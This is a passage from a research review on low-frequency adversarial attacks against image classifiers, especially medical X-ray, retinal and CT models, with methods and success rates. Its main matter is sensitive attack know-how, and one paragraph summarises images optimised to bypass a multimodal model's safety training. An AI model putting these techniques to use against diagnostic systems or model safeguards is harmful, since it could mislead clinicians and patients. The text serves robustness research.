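4. If neither helps, discard the direction. Repeat until the label changes.

In the plain version, each direction is one colour value of one pixel, and a step of 0.2 changes it by 51 grey levels. In the DCT version, each direction is one cosine wave in one colour channel. A step has the same L2 size but spreads over 50,176 pixels, changing each by at most about half a grey level. Because the directions are at right angles to each other, the L2 size after *T* kept steps is 0.2√*T*, which is 2 after 100 steps and 4 after 400.

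On ResNet-50, 98% of the sampled low-frequency waves lowered the score when added or subtracted, compared with 73% of single-pixel changes. The DCT version of the attack starts with the lowest eighth of the frequencies and adds another 1/32 each time it has tried them all, so the perturbation may not stay smooth over a long run.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Aim | Median queries, all directions | Median queries, low-frequency start or block | Saving |
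|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Label | Any wrong label | 4,020 | 1,128 | 3.6 times |
| NES | Score | Chosen label | 22,389 | 12,444 | 1.8 times |
| SimBA | Score | Any wrong label | 944 | 582 | 1.6 times |
| SimBA | Score | Chosen label | 7,038 | 4,854 | 1.4 times |

The rows allow perturbations of different sizes, so results can be compared fairly only within each row. For SimBA, the smooth search also ended with smaller perturbations. When any wrong label counted as a success, their average L2 size was 3.06, against 3.98 for the unrestricted search. This is possible even though the best smooth perturbation is larger than the best unrestricted one, because neither version of SimBA finds the best one.

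When SimBA had to reach a chosen label, the pixel version succeeded on every image and the DCT version on 96.5%. The DCT version had a lower median number of queries but a higher mean (8,824 against 7,899), because a few images took very many queries. Some photographs seem to have no smooth perturbation that is easy to find.

If 40% of the squared gradient lay in the low-frequency block, the linear model would predict a roughly fivefold reduction in the number of fixed-size steps SimBA needs, but the measured reduction was only 1.6-fold. Part of the reason may be that changing a single pixel by 51 grey levels goes far outside the range where the gradient describes the network's response.

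SimBA also worked on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service. In a test on 50 photographs, it removed the service's top three labels from about 70% of them within 5,000 queries per image. That many queries cost $7.50 at the time.

### Frequency masks as a control

Searches limited to smooth perturbations might do better only because they have fewer directions to try. Yash Sharma, Gavin Weiguang Ding and Marcus Brubaker tested this explanation with frequency masks in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*.

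Each of the four masks (low, middle, high and random) kept the same number of DCT coefficients. The attack was a variant of PGD that steps along a running average of past gradients. The test set was 1,000 photographs, each 299 pixels wide. The limit ε was 16/255 when the attack could cause any wrong label and 32/255 when it had to cause a chosen one. The main low-frequency mask kept a 128 by 128 block, or 18.3% of the coefficients. Its shortest wave is about five pixels long, so it allows much finer patterns than *r* = 1/8 does.

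The low-frequency mask beat the other three in every setting, so the smaller search space cannot explain its advantage. It beat the unrestricted attack, which used no mask, against some targets, but the unrestricted attack did better against NASNet, a network trained only on ordinary photographs. Low-frequency perturbations also transferred no better than unrestricted ones from one such network to another.

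Against defended networks, however, Sharma and colleagues found that low-frequency perturbations succeeded far more often than unrestricted ones. They took an adversarially trained network and added, one at a time, the image-cleaning steps from the four best defences in a 2017 competition: a trained denoiser, random resizing and padding, a set of geometric distortions, and median smoothing. They computed the perturbations on the adversarially trained network alone, then tested them on the full defences. The low-frequency perturbations succeeded exactly as often with the denoiser, which had won the competition, as without it.

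Without the cleaning steps, the low-frequency mask helped the attacker against the adversarially trained network when the attack took a single step or aimed for a chosen label. It gave no advantage when the attack took ten steps and any wrong label would do, because the unrestricted attack also succeeded consistently in that case. The defended networks were about as vulnerable to smooth perturbations as the undefended one. In linear terms, their training seems to have shrunk |*w*| and left |*Pw*| roughly unchanged. Maiya and colleagues later found that adversarial training helped across the whole frequency spectrum on ImageNet, so this result may reflect the defences of 2017 more than adversarial training in general.

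Low-frequency perturbations lost their advantage on the 32-pixel photographs of CIFAR-10. The target was the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which misclassified 12.9% of images before any attack. A white-box attack succeeded 54.6% of the time with all frequencies, 37.0% with an 8 by 8 block and 26.5% with a 4 by 4 block. Sharma and colleagues attributed this to the small images. A block with *r* = 1/8 has only 48 coefficients on a 32-pixel colour photograph, against 2,352 on a 224-pixel one. The target's training also differed from that of the ImageNet networks, but SimBA showed no low-frequency advantage on an undefended CIFAR-10 network either. Its DCT version needed slightly more queries on average than its pixel version, 353 against 322.

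Sharma and colleagues could also see the smooth perturbations at ε = 16/255, a limit that researchers generally took to be invisible. A photograph of a standing woman was still recognisable but had blotches of shading. The much smaller perturbations of Guo and colleagues, with a root-mean-square change of about 2 grey levels at *r* = 1/8, did not have this problem. Both groups judged visibility by looking at their own examples.

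### Tests since 2025

Recent work has moved to vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures. The recent experiment most similar to the mask experiment is in *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026), which ran PGD with ε = 8/255 against Qwen3-VL-2B on 400 multiple-choice questions about pictures. The attack succeeded on 79.0% of questions when restricted to low frequencies, 82.25% when restricted to high frequencies and 81.25% with no restriction. The highest and lowest figures differ by thirteen questions, which is too small a difference to distinguish the three. This agrees with Sharma and colleagues' finding that low-frequency attacks have no special advantage against undefended networks.

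Wani and colleagues concluded that the model is sensitive across the spectrum and does not depend mainly on low frequencies. However, they compared frequency bands at a single budget at which every attack succeeded about four times in five, which makes differences between bands hard to detect. Smaller budgets might have revealed them. In their random control, unoptimised noise changed about half of the model's answers in every band, while low-frequency PGD changed 95.5%. Optimisation therefore accounts for about half of the answers that low-frequency PGD changed.

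Accuracy does vary with frequency when the noise is confined to narrower bands. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) first measured which frequencies two InternVL3 models detect best, then added random noise of equal size centred on one frequency at a time. Accuracy fell most at the frequencies to which the models were most sensitive. The paper calls this noise adversarial, although it is random and not optimised against the models.

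Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations*, optimised perturbations using only the models' answers. They avoided low frequencies because changes there were visible, so the study cannot show how the same models would respond to smooth shading. High-frequency changes lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's average "realness" rating for one set of real photographs from 9.18 to 8.48 out of 10, but the share it rated as real barely changed, from 91.6% to 91.0%.

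The frequencies an attack relies on can change as it runs if it is free to use any of them. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) examined images optimised to bypass a multimodal model's safety training. The attack did not yet work after 50 steps. It then came to depend mainly on low frequencies, and by step 750 removing a single high-frequency band broke it. This fits the earlier observation that smooth perturbations take fewer steps to find. It also means that the spectrum of a finished attack depends partly on when the attacker stopped.

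In newer image classifiers, too, the frequencies that an unrestricted attack uses vary with the network and its training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) found that PGD perturbations on ImageNet relied more on middle frequencies against an ordinary vision transformer than against an adversarially trained one. Chen and colleagues' result for transformers held for four attack methods, but only on small images.

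Black-box attacks still regularly limit their search to low frequencies. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) searched the same 28 by 28 block per colour channel, 2,352 numbers in total, and used SimBA's DCT version as a benchmark. *AdvSplat* (2026) attacked models that build three-dimensional scenes from photographs. To save queries, it split each image into small blocks and changed only the low-frequency coefficients in each. These changes can differ abruptly between blocks, so they need not be smooth across the whole image.

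Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, chose blocks because networks tend to be more vulnerable to block-shaped artefacts. They added noise at one block frequency at a time to 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The damage declined unevenly from low to high frequencies for a convolutional network, a vision transformer and an adversarially trained network. They then built starting patterns for a label-only attack by giving random noise the same spectrum as the photograph and keeping only the signs of the result. On ResNet-50, these patterns changed the label at an average L2 size of 28.9, compared with 49.4 for ordinary random noise.

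Their comparison also included RayS, an older attack that starts by brightening every pixel equally. This is the smoothest possible change, but it was the worst starting point in the comparison, with perturbations averaging 147.8 in L2 size. Pixels had to be brightened by about half the range from black to white before the label changed. Low frequency alone therefore does not make a perturbation effective. Networks trained on photographs probably learn to ignore overall brightness because it varies widely between photographs.

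### The gap between photographs and radiographs

Hospitals standardise exposure, so a chest X-ray classifier may see less variation in brightness during training than a photograph classifier does. It could therefore be more sensitive to a uniform shift in brightness than the RayS figure for photographs suggests.

Photographs also differ from ordinary X-rays in having colour as well as brightness. Liu and colleagues reported that a network's sensitivity to each frequency follows the spectrum of the photographs themselves, but for ResNet-50 the correlation was 0.91 and 0.96 in the two colour channels and only 0.03 in the brightness channel. The spectrum of radiographs may therefore not predict the weak points of a radiograph classifier. Guo and colleagues' attack produced coloured patches, which an attacker cannot add to an X-ray without editing the image after the software has copied it into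 three channels.

The number of categories also affects the difficulty. With ImageNet's 1,000 labels, an attacker who accepts any wrong answer can move an image into the nearest similar category, and SimBA did this with a median of 582 queries. Forcing a particular label took 4,854. A normal-or-pneumonia classifier has only one wrong answer for each image, and how close the image is to it depends on the patient's score and the operating point. Neither ImageNet figure predicts how many queries an attack on such a classifier would need.

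The 40% share applies to one network and one collection of photographs. Lu and colleagues found that networks pretrained on the same photographs can keep much of their frequency preference when retrained on medical scans, but |*Pw*| still has to be measured on radiographs.

It is also easy to tell when an attack on a photograph classifier has caused an error. A dog with a faint shadow across it is still a dog, so the original label stays correct. On a chest film, however, a smooth bright patch about 26 mm wide can resemble the opacity that the classifier is supposed to find. If a perturbation adds such a patch, a radiologist who saw only the altered film might agree with the classifier.

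## Experiments on medical classifiers: perturbations limited to low frequencies

Koga and Takemoto ran the most direct test of smooth perturbations on diagnostic classifiers. They attacked networks for three tasks: sorting colour photographs of skin lesions into seven types, classifying retinal scans as normal or as one of three diseases, and detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. The retinal scans came from optical coherence tomography (OCT), which shows the layers of the retina in cross-section. For each task they used Inception V3, ResNet50 and VGG16, pretrained on ImageNet and retrained on medical images 299 pixels wide.

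### One smooth pattern for many images

SimBA builds a new perturbation for every image. Koga and Takemoto kept its random search but looked for one pattern δ that would work on a whole set of images *X*. Each step picks a slow cosine wave at random, adds or subtracts a small amount of it, trims the result to the budget and submits every image in the set with the new pattern. The new pattern δ′ replaces the old one if

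$$\sum_{x \in X} p\big(C(x)\,|\,x+\delta'\big) < \sum_{x \in X} p\big(C(x)\,|\,x+\delta\big)$$

where *C*(*x*) is the label the classifier gave the unaltered image and *p* is its score for that label. To force a chosen label, the search instead keeps any change that raises the total score for that label. It stops when it has succeeded on every image or after 5,000 steps.

Because the rule adds up scores, a step that greatly disrupts the classifier on a few images can be accepted even if it slightly helps the classifier on many others. The attacker doesn't need to know the correct diagnoses, but does need the classifier's scores and similar images. Koga and Takemoto built the patterns from 1,000 skin photographs, 800 retinal scans and 200 chest X-rays from the test sets, then measured the attack on the remaining test images. Using fewer images produced weaker patterns. With 100 skin photographs,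 the pattern changed the labels of more than half the new images for two of the networks but only about 30% for ResNet50. With 500, it changed more than 60% for all three.

Each step takes one or two queries per image, so a full run on the chest X-rays can take two million queries. SimBA's median was 582 for a single photograph. Koga and Takemoto thought the number of queries mattered little, because the attacker computes the pattern once and can then reuse it. That is reasonable if the attacker has a private copy of the software, but sending two million X-rays through a hospital's system would probably attract attention.

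If the 9.4% frequency limit applies to each side, there were 784 waves to search on a greyscale image. The shortest is about 22 pixels long, and 5,000 steps are enough to try each wave about six times.

The budget was 4% of the average image norm for skin photographs and chest X-rays, and 8% for OCT. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) reported the averages needed to convert these percentages to grey levels in an earlier paper on the same networks, *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*. Under an L2 budget, the root-mean-square change is about 5.4 grey levels for chest X-rays, 6.6 for skin photographs and 4.0 for OCT. The OCT figure is the lowest despite the larger percentage because most of an OCT image is dark. Under an L-infinity budget, the peak change is about 10 grey levels for chest X-rays, 9.5 for skin photographs and 20 for OCT.

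The table gives the fooling rate, the percentage of images whose predicted label changed. The figures in brackets are for random patterns of the same size.

| Images and budget | Inception V3 | ResNet50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, L2 | 78.8 (13.6) | 71.9 (11.1) | 76.6 (5.3) |
| Skin, L-infinity | 65.6 (10.2) | 33.9 (8.6) | 38.9 (3.6) |
| OCT, L2 | 31.7 (1.6) | 5.5 (1.3) | 40.9 (0.7) |
| OCT, L-infinity | 44.9 (3.3) | 69.3 (4.3) | 75.1 (2.0) |
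| Chest X-ray, L2 | 41.8 (2.1) | 51.5 (5.9) | 50.0 (1.8) |
| Chest X-ray, L-infinity | 44.1 (2.6) | 50.9 (6.2) | 50.0 (2.4) |

The type of budget made a large difference, apparently because the two budgets allowed different amounts of change. On OCT, the L-infinity budget allowed peaks of 20 grey levels while the L2 budget held the typical change to 4, and the L-infinity patterns did better against all three networks. On the skin photographs, the L2 budget was looser and the L2 patterns did better. The highest and lowest rates in the table, 78.8% and 5.5%, therefore partly reflect how loose each budget was.

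The L-infinity patterns may also not be entirely smooth, because the search keeps them within the L-infinity limit by cutting off any peaks above it, which adds higher frequencies than the search started with. For an L2 limit, the search instead shrinks the whole pattern, which leaves its frequencies unchanged.

The linear model predicts something like the 50% ceiling on the chest X-rays. A fixed pattern shifts every image's score by the same amount, *w*·δ, so it can push normal images towards pneumonia or pneumonia images towards normal, but not both.

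### What smoothness contributed

Koga and Takemoto's results show that low-frequency waves were enough for the attack to succeed for most of the combinations of task, network and budget. The results can't show that smoothness caused the success, because Koga and Takemoto did not run the same search with high-frequency waves or with waves of all frequencies.

Koga and Takemoto drew their random controls from all possible directions, which gives patterns that look like static. Guo and colleagues had found that smooth random noise fools a photograph classifier more often than static of the same size, so smooth random controls would probably have had higher rates than those in brackets. The rates on the skin photographs are far enough above their controls that they would still exceed those of smooth controls, but ResNet50's 5.5% on OCT, against a control of 1.3%, might not.

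The attack by Hirano and colleagues, which used the networks' weights and set no limit on frequency, comes closest to an unrestricted comparison. For each training image in turn, it computed an FGSM step, added the step to a running pattern and trimmed the pattern to the budget. Across seven architectures, the resulting patterns changed 83% to 95% of labels on skin photographs, 50% to 75% on OCT and 49% to 82% on chest X-rays. On the networks that the two studies shared, the gap varied widely. For Inception V3 on skin photographs, the L2 patterns changed 92.2% of labels, compared with 78.8% for the smooth search. For ResNet50 on OCT, they changed 71.2%, compared with 5.5%, even though the white-box attack had a smaller budget (6%, compared with 8%).

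The difference grows when the attacker wants a particular label. The next table shows the share of images that were classified as the target label, using L2 patterns for skin and chest images. For OCT, the smooth search used an L-infinity budget and the white-box attack used an L2 budget. The white-box attack also had a smaller budget throughout, at 2% for skin and chest images and 6% for OCT.

| Target label | Share before attack | Smooth search: Inception V3 / ResNet50 / VGG16 | White-box attack: Inception V3 / ResNet50 / VGG16 |
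|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | about 50 | 91.8 / 97.6 / 97.1 | 93.3 / 95.2 / 95.0 |
| Normal chest | about 50 | 67.1 / 53.8 / 97.4 | 96.1 / 95.7 / 95.6 |
| Abnormal vessels under the retina | about 25 | 92.2 / 93.5 / 97.9 | 95.9 / 98.5 / 97.7 |
| Normal retina | about 25 | 27.3 / 28.6 / 25.1 | 84.1 / 84.9 / 32.4 |
| Melanoma | about 10 | 60.9 / 81.2 / 79.0 | 94.4 / 92.4 / 40.4 |
| Ordinary mole | about 65 | 63.8 / 76.0 / 80.0 | 93.3 / 97.9 / 89.6 |

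The smooth search could usually make a healthy image look diseased to the classifier, but it mostly failed to make a diseased one look healthy. Koga and Takemoto attributed this to the limited information that scores provide and to imbalanced data. If 65% of skin photographs are already labelled as moles, an attack toward that label can gain little. Imbalance can't explain the OCT and chest results, though, because those test sets had equal numbers of images in each class.

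The smoothness of the perturbations is another possible explanation. A broad bright pattern might add something like haze to a clear lung, while erasing an opacity would require a dark patch in the right place, which differs from patient to patient. However, one smooth pattern made VGG16 label 97.4% of chest X-rays normal, which is a counterexample.

The two attacks differ in too many ways to settle this. Hirano and colleagues used gradients, all frequencies and roughly 7 to 10 times as many images, and any of these could account for their better results. A cleaner experiment would rerun the gradient attack with each step restricted to the same 784 waves. The ratio of the restricted attack's budget to the unrestricted attack's budget at the same success rate would give a rough estimate of |*w*|/|*Pw*| on radiographs.

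Hirano and colleagues also found a pattern that contradicts the linear prediction for chest X-rays. A single L2 pattern made Inception V3 classify 80% of the normal images as pneumonia and 84% of the pneumonia images as normal. A fixed pattern shifts a linear score equally for every image and so cannot swap the classes, which means the network must have responded to the pattern in opposite ways depending on the image. The VGG networks behaved more like linear classifiers. An L2 pattern made VGG16 label most X-rays as pneumonia, and another made VGG19 label most as normal. The tendency towards pneumonia in the smooth search may therefore depend more on the network and the method than on chest X-rays.

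### Moving a perturbation to another model

Universal patterns transferred poorly between architectures. Hirano and colleagues built L2 patterns against Inception V3 and tested them on the other six architectures, where they changed an average of about 45% of labels on skin photographs, 10% on chest X-rays and 2% on OCT. Random patterns had changed between 2% and 7% of chest X-ray labels, so the transferred patterns were only slightly more effective there. Patterns meant to force a chosen label did no better on a new architecture than no pattern at all. The poor transfer conflicts with earlier results on photographs, and Hirano and colleagues suggested that the smaller number of classes and the lack of colour might be responsible. Koga and Takemoto did not test whether their smooth patterns transfer between networks.

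An attacker may not need medical images. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* reports that existing algorithms can build universal patterns from ordinary photographs that fool medical classifiers. The paper attributes this weakness to the tested networks' pretraining on photographs.

Perturbations made for a single image transfer much better, but how well they transfer depends on what the source and target models have in common. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) varied the starting weights, the training data and the architecture separately. The models detected diabetic eye disease on retinal photographs, 14 findings on chest X-rays and cancer in slides of lymph node tissue. The attacks were FGSM and PGD with ε = 0.02 (about 2.5 grey levels) on images scaled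 from −1 to 1, and the attacker could not query the target model.

They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and an AUC of 0 means the classifier ranks every healthy image above every diseased one. Each reported AUC is an average over both attacks and two architectures.

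| Target and substitute | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained target, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Both pretrained, same architecture | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both pretrained, different architectures | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Target with random starting weights, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Both from random weights, same architecture | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
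| Same, with substitute trained on other patients | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Different architectures and other patients | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different architectures and half as many other patients | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

On the retinal photographs and chest X-rays, attacks transferred much better when both networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, even if their architectures differed. On the lymph node slides, pretraining did not improve the classifier and made attacks transfer less well. Bortsova and colleagues suggested that pretrained networks keep some of the same features, so their decision boundaries lie close together. Most of the medical classifiers described so far, including the pneumonia classifiers of Kabak and colleagues, started from ImageNet weights.

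Attacks also transferred less well between networks trained on different patients from the same collection, and the drop was larger when the substitute network had a smaller training set. For chest X-rays, changing the architecture affected transfer more than changing the patients. A classifier that a hospital trains on its own private images would probably be harder to attack this way than most published transfer results suggest.

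Ma and colleagues concluded from white-box tests that medical classifiers are easier to attack than photograph classifiers. Bortsova and colleagues were more cautious, because when they had no access to the target model, their perturbations became visible before they became very effective. On the chest X-rays, the researchers could already see a subtle change at 2.5 grey levels.

None of these perturbations had a frequency limit, and the control was the same perturbation with its pixels shuffled. At ε = 0.02, the shuffled control left the AUC on chest X-rays at 0.75, the same as without an attack. The control matches the size of the original perturbation, but shuffling turns any smooth pattern into noise, so it can't separate the effect of optimisation from the effect of adding something smooth. It is still unknown whether smooth perturbations transfer better between radiograph classifiers.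 This is plausible because Lu and colleagues found that networks keep much of the frequency preference they acquired in pretraining.

### Transfer in segmentation models

The strongest evidence that low-frequency changes transfer between medical models comes from segmentation, where a network outlines an organ or tumour by labelling every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel). The usual measure of accuracy is the Dice score, which is twice the volume shared by the network's outline and the correct one, divided by the sum of their volumes. It is expressed here as a percentage, so a perfect match scores 100.

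Hanif, Naseer and colleagues (2023) developed the main attack in *Frequency Domain Adversarial Training for Robust Volumetric Medical Segmentation* and called it VAFA, for volumetric adversarial frequency attack. It works much like JPEG compression. VAFA splits a scan into cubes, takes the three-dimensional DCT of each, divides every coefficient *c* by a whole number *q*, rounds the result and multiplies by *q* again:

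$$c' = q\cdot\mathrm{round}(c/q)$$

JPEG uses a table of *q* values chosen to make the lost detail hard to see. VAFA uses gradients to find a table that damages the segmentation as much as possible while keeping the scan's structure similar to the original's by a standard measure. The perturbation budget is a cap, q_max, on *q* and has no simple equivalent in ε.

Ordinary rounding can't change a coefficient by more than *q*/2 or by more than its own size. Fine detail usually has small coefficients, which the attack can only delete. Low frequencies usually have the largest coefficients, so they have the most room to change. VAFA has no explicit low-frequency limit, but its rounding probably favours low frequencies anyway.

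Hanif and colleagues varied the cube size in an attack on a segmentation network whose Dice score on abdominal CT scans was 74.3 before the attack. The score fell to 63.5 with cubes 4 voxels wide, 41.3 at 16 voxels and 28.1 at 96 voxels. The attack has one adjustable number per voxel at every cube size, so larger cubes don't give it more numbers to tune, but they do allow much longer waves. They also made the altered scans somewhat less similar to the originals, so wavelength may not be the whole explanation.

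*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models* (Malik, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) compares VAFA with FGSM and PGD on six networks and four collections of scans: two of abdominal CT, one of cardiac MRI, and one of CT and PET of head and neck tumours. The pixel attacks used ε = 8/255, and VAFA used q_max = 30. The table gives the average fall in Dice score, in points. The transfer columns are for perturbations computed on UNet and used on the other five networks.

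| Scans | White-box PGD | White-box VAFA | Transferred PGD | Transferred FGSM | Transferred VAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT (BTCV) | 41.3 | 56.2 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 43.4 |
| Abdominal CT (AbdomenCT-1k) | 47.9 | 58.7 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 49.1 |
| Cardiac MRI (ACDC) | 61.5 | 33.0 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 23.3 |
| Head and neck tumours (Hecktor) | 38.9 | 26.7 | 5.7 | 12.7 | 8.4 |

When the attacker had access to the model's weights, PGD did more damage than VAFA on the cardiac and tumour scans. When transferred to other models, PGD had almost no effect on the abdominal and cardiac scans, while VAFA still cut the Dice score by 23 to 49 points. On the tumour scans, however, FGSM transferred better than VAFA.

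The size of the VAFA result depends heavily on the budget in at least one collection. Malik and colleagues also reported scores with the budget, q_max, reduced to 20. On the BTCV scans, the average loss from UNet's perturbations falls from 43 points to about 11. On the AbdomenCT-1k scans it stays at 49 points, and it isn't clear why.

To find which frequencies caused the damage, Malik and colleagues took the difference between the altered and original scans, kept only some of its DCT coefficients and added the result back to the original. On inputs 96 voxels wide, their low-frequency filters kept the lowest 8, 16 or 32 coefficients along each side, or *r* = 1/12, 1/6 and 1/3. For VAFA, the low frequencies accounted for most of the damage in all six networks. The largest low-frequency filter keeps only 3.7% of the coefficients, while the band labelled high, from 16 to 96, contains well over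 half.

The filtering results are therefore good evidence that low-frequency changes caused the drop in performance, but they don't show that the networks are most sensitive to low frequencies. Showing that would require perturbations of equal size in each band, and VAFA's rounding rule probably puts more of the change into low frequencies. The bands also overlap, since the middle one runs from 16 to 48.

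Pixel attacks depended less on low frequencies. Their low-frequency parts still caused much of the damage, but on the cardiac and AbdomenCT-1k scans their high-frequency parts also noticeably reduced performance. Medical networks can therefore be vulnerable to both low- and high-frequency perturbations, much like the photograph classifiers that Yin and colleagues studied.

VAFA may also not be adversarial in the usual sense when it is transferred to a new network. On the BTCV scans, perturbations computed on UNet lowered UNet's Dice score by 56.2 points and lowered the score of a different network, UMamba-E, by 57.7. An attack that exploited a particular weakness of UNet would normally harm other networks less, so the compression may have destroyed information that all the networks needed. Malik and colleagues used Gaussian noise as a control. It barely affected any network, but it changes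 the scans differently from compression. A better control would compress the scans with a random quantization table under the same q_max.

The networks were also trained on the same scans, which Bortsova and colleagues found favours transfer. Malik and colleagues suggested instead that changes to frequencies affect general patterns many networks depend on. Their experiment is compatible with both explanations, and testing networks trained on scans from different hospitals would help to distinguish them.

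### Attacks on other frequency bands

In *On Frequency Domain Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Volumetric Medical Image Segmentation*, Hanif, Naseer and colleagues (2025) presented a newer attack that multiplies each DCT coefficient by an optimised factor instead of rounding it. They applied it to low, middle and high frequency bands, testing three networks on abdominal CT and cardiac MRI. They reported high success rates, less computation and better transfer than earlier attacks. Multiplication changes a coefficient in proportion to its size, so here too the same factor produces larger changes at the low frequencies of a typical scan.

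Another attack, described in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2026), targets the middle of the spectrum because tissue texture is concentrated there. It takes the Fourier transform of an ultrasound image, selects a band and disturbs it with random phase noise. The lower edge of the band lies between 5 and 38 cycles across the image, and the upper edge between 38 and 102. Because ultrasound images are full of fine speckle, an attack designed around texture may suit them better than one designed around smooth shading.

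The stated percentages imply images about 256 pixels wide. At that width, a block with *r* = 1/8 reaches about 16 cycles per image, so a band that starts at 5 cycles includes many waves that would count as low frequency in Guo and colleagues' experiments. Cycles per image, or wavelength in millimetres on the patient, would be more useful for comparing such attacks than the names of the bands.

### Medical foundation models

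Foundation models are large networks trained on broad collections of data and then used for many tasks. Malik and colleagues tested one such model, SAM-Med3D, which was trained on large sets of segmented medical scans. Perturbations from the pixel attacks hardly transferred to it. VAFA's transferred better, but they lowered its Dice score less than those of networks trained on a single collection. Malik and colleagues attributed this resistance to the breadth of its training.

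Their band-by-band filtering covered only the six smaller networks, so the SAM-Med3D result can't be attributed to low frequencies. Few studies seem to have tested attacks limited to one frequency band at a time on a medical foundation model. Wani et al. and Vice et al. ran their band tests on general vision-language models.

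## Experiments on medical classifiers: shading and exposure changes

Koga and Takemoto kept their perturbations smooth by building them from low-frequency cosine waves. An attacker can also make a smooth change by imitating an imaging fault, such as uneven radiation across a chest film or uneven light on a retina. Such faults occur in routine imaging, so the altered image can look ordinary even when its pixel values change by much more than a budget of 8/255 allows. These attacks mostly replace the pixel budget with a model of the fault.

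### The bias field as an attack

Because the logarithm of a bias field *b* adds to that of the image, an attacker can run FGSM or PGD on log *b*. If log *b* may vary by 0.1 either way, each pixel can change by about 10% of its own brightness rather than by a fixed amount. At the unaltered image, the gradient of the score with respect to log *b* is *w*⊙*x*, as in the linear argument for multiplied shading.

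Tian, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-Based X-Ray Recognition*, first tried this with no restriction on the shape of *b*. The attack fooled a ResNet50, but the field looked like static, which no X-ray machine would produce. They then forced the field to be a polynomial in the pixel's position:

$$\log b_i = \sum_{\substack{t,\,l\,\ge\,D_0\\ t+l\,\le\,D}} a_{t,l}\,u_i^{\,t}\,v_i^{\,l}$$

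Here *u* and *v* are the horizontal and vertical positions of pixel *i*, and the attacker tunes the coefficients *a*. Low-degree terms vary gradually across the whole image, and higher-degree terms vary faster. In the main experiment, the highest degree *D* was 10 and the lowest power $D_0$ was 1.

The positions *u* and *v* come from a warped grid. The attacker moves 16 by 16 control points, and a thin plate spline smoothly bends the space between them. This lets the shading change faster in one part of the film than in another. The formula has 45 coefficients at this setting (the paper gives 55), and the control points add 512 coordinates. The attacker therefore tunes fewer than 600 numbers, compared with 50,176 in an unrestricted attack on a 224 by 224 grey image.

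The attack then solves

$$\max_{a,\,\theta}\; J\big(\log x + \log b(a,\theta),\, y\big) \;-\; \lambda_a\|a\|_1 \;-\; \lambda_\theta\|\theta-\theta_0\|_1$$

where *J* is the classification loss, θ holds the control points and θ₀ is their unwarped position. The first penalty adds up the absolute values of the coefficients and pushes most of them towards zero. The second keeps the grid from bending far. The two weights λ set how much attack strength to give up for smoothness.

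Neither penalty strictly limits how much the field can brighten or darken the film. The attack takes ten steps of 0.06, so a coefficient can move up to 0.6 from its starting value. If positions run from 0 to 1, a single coefficient of 0.6 brightens the far corner by 82%.

### Results on pneumonia X-rays

Tian and colleagues used a public collection of 5,863 chest X-rays labelled normal or pneumonia. They fine-tuned three pretrained networks, which reached accuracies of 88% to 89%. They then compared the bias field with five noise attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.1, or about 25 grey levels. The success rates appear to be percentages of the roughly 550 test images that each network had classified correctly, since they differ by multiples of about 0.18 percentage points.

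| Attack computed on | Success on that network (%) | Success on the other two (%) | Best noise attack on the other two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 38.69 | MobileNet 7.57, DenseNet121 14.05 | 1.08, 0.18 |
| DenseNet121 | 34.49 | ResNet50 7.78, MobileNet 5.95 | 2.53, 1.26 |
| MobileNet | 33.51 | ResNet50 20.07, DenseNet121 18.98 | 0.72, 0.18 |

Four of the five noise attacks fooled ResNet50 on every image, and the fifth, the one-step FGSM, fooled it on 67.8%. The bias field attack fooled it on 38.69%. A lower white-box rate is expected for the bias field attack because it has fewer than 600 numbers to tune and a penalty on using them.

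The smooth perturbations, however, transferred better between networks than noise did. Tian and colleagues argued that noise fits the quirks of one network, while a smooth, realistic perturbation exposes a weakness that several networks share. That may be right, but I would not rely on this comparison, because the noise attacks transferred suspiciously badly.

Bortsova and colleagues found that perturbations of only 2.5 grey levels transferred well between pretrained chest X-ray networks. Tian and colleagues also scored the images with BRISQUE, which measures how natural an image looks without comparing it to the original (lower is better). The iterative noise attacks scored about 30, almost the same as the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that works. The noise attacks therefore probably stopped well short of their limit of 25 grey levels, and a perturbation that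 barely crosses one network's decision boundary is unlikely to cross another's.

The ablation tested which parts of the field affected attack success. With the 16 by 16 grid, raising the polynomial's starting power from 0 to 1, 2 and 3 reduced white-box success on ResNet50 from 38.34% to 36.89%, 29.48% and 18.81%. Transfer to DenseNet121 fell from 14.42% to 2.19%. The fineness of the warp had little effect, as grids from 4 by 4 to 16 by 16 all gave about 38%.

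The ablation suggests that broad shading causes most of the effect and local adjustment little, but it changes the size of the perturbation as well as its smoothness. Removing the low powers leaves 15 coefficients instead of 66, by the formula, and weakens the field. If positions run from 0 to 1, *uv* is 0.25 at the centre of the film and *u*³*v*³ is 0.016.

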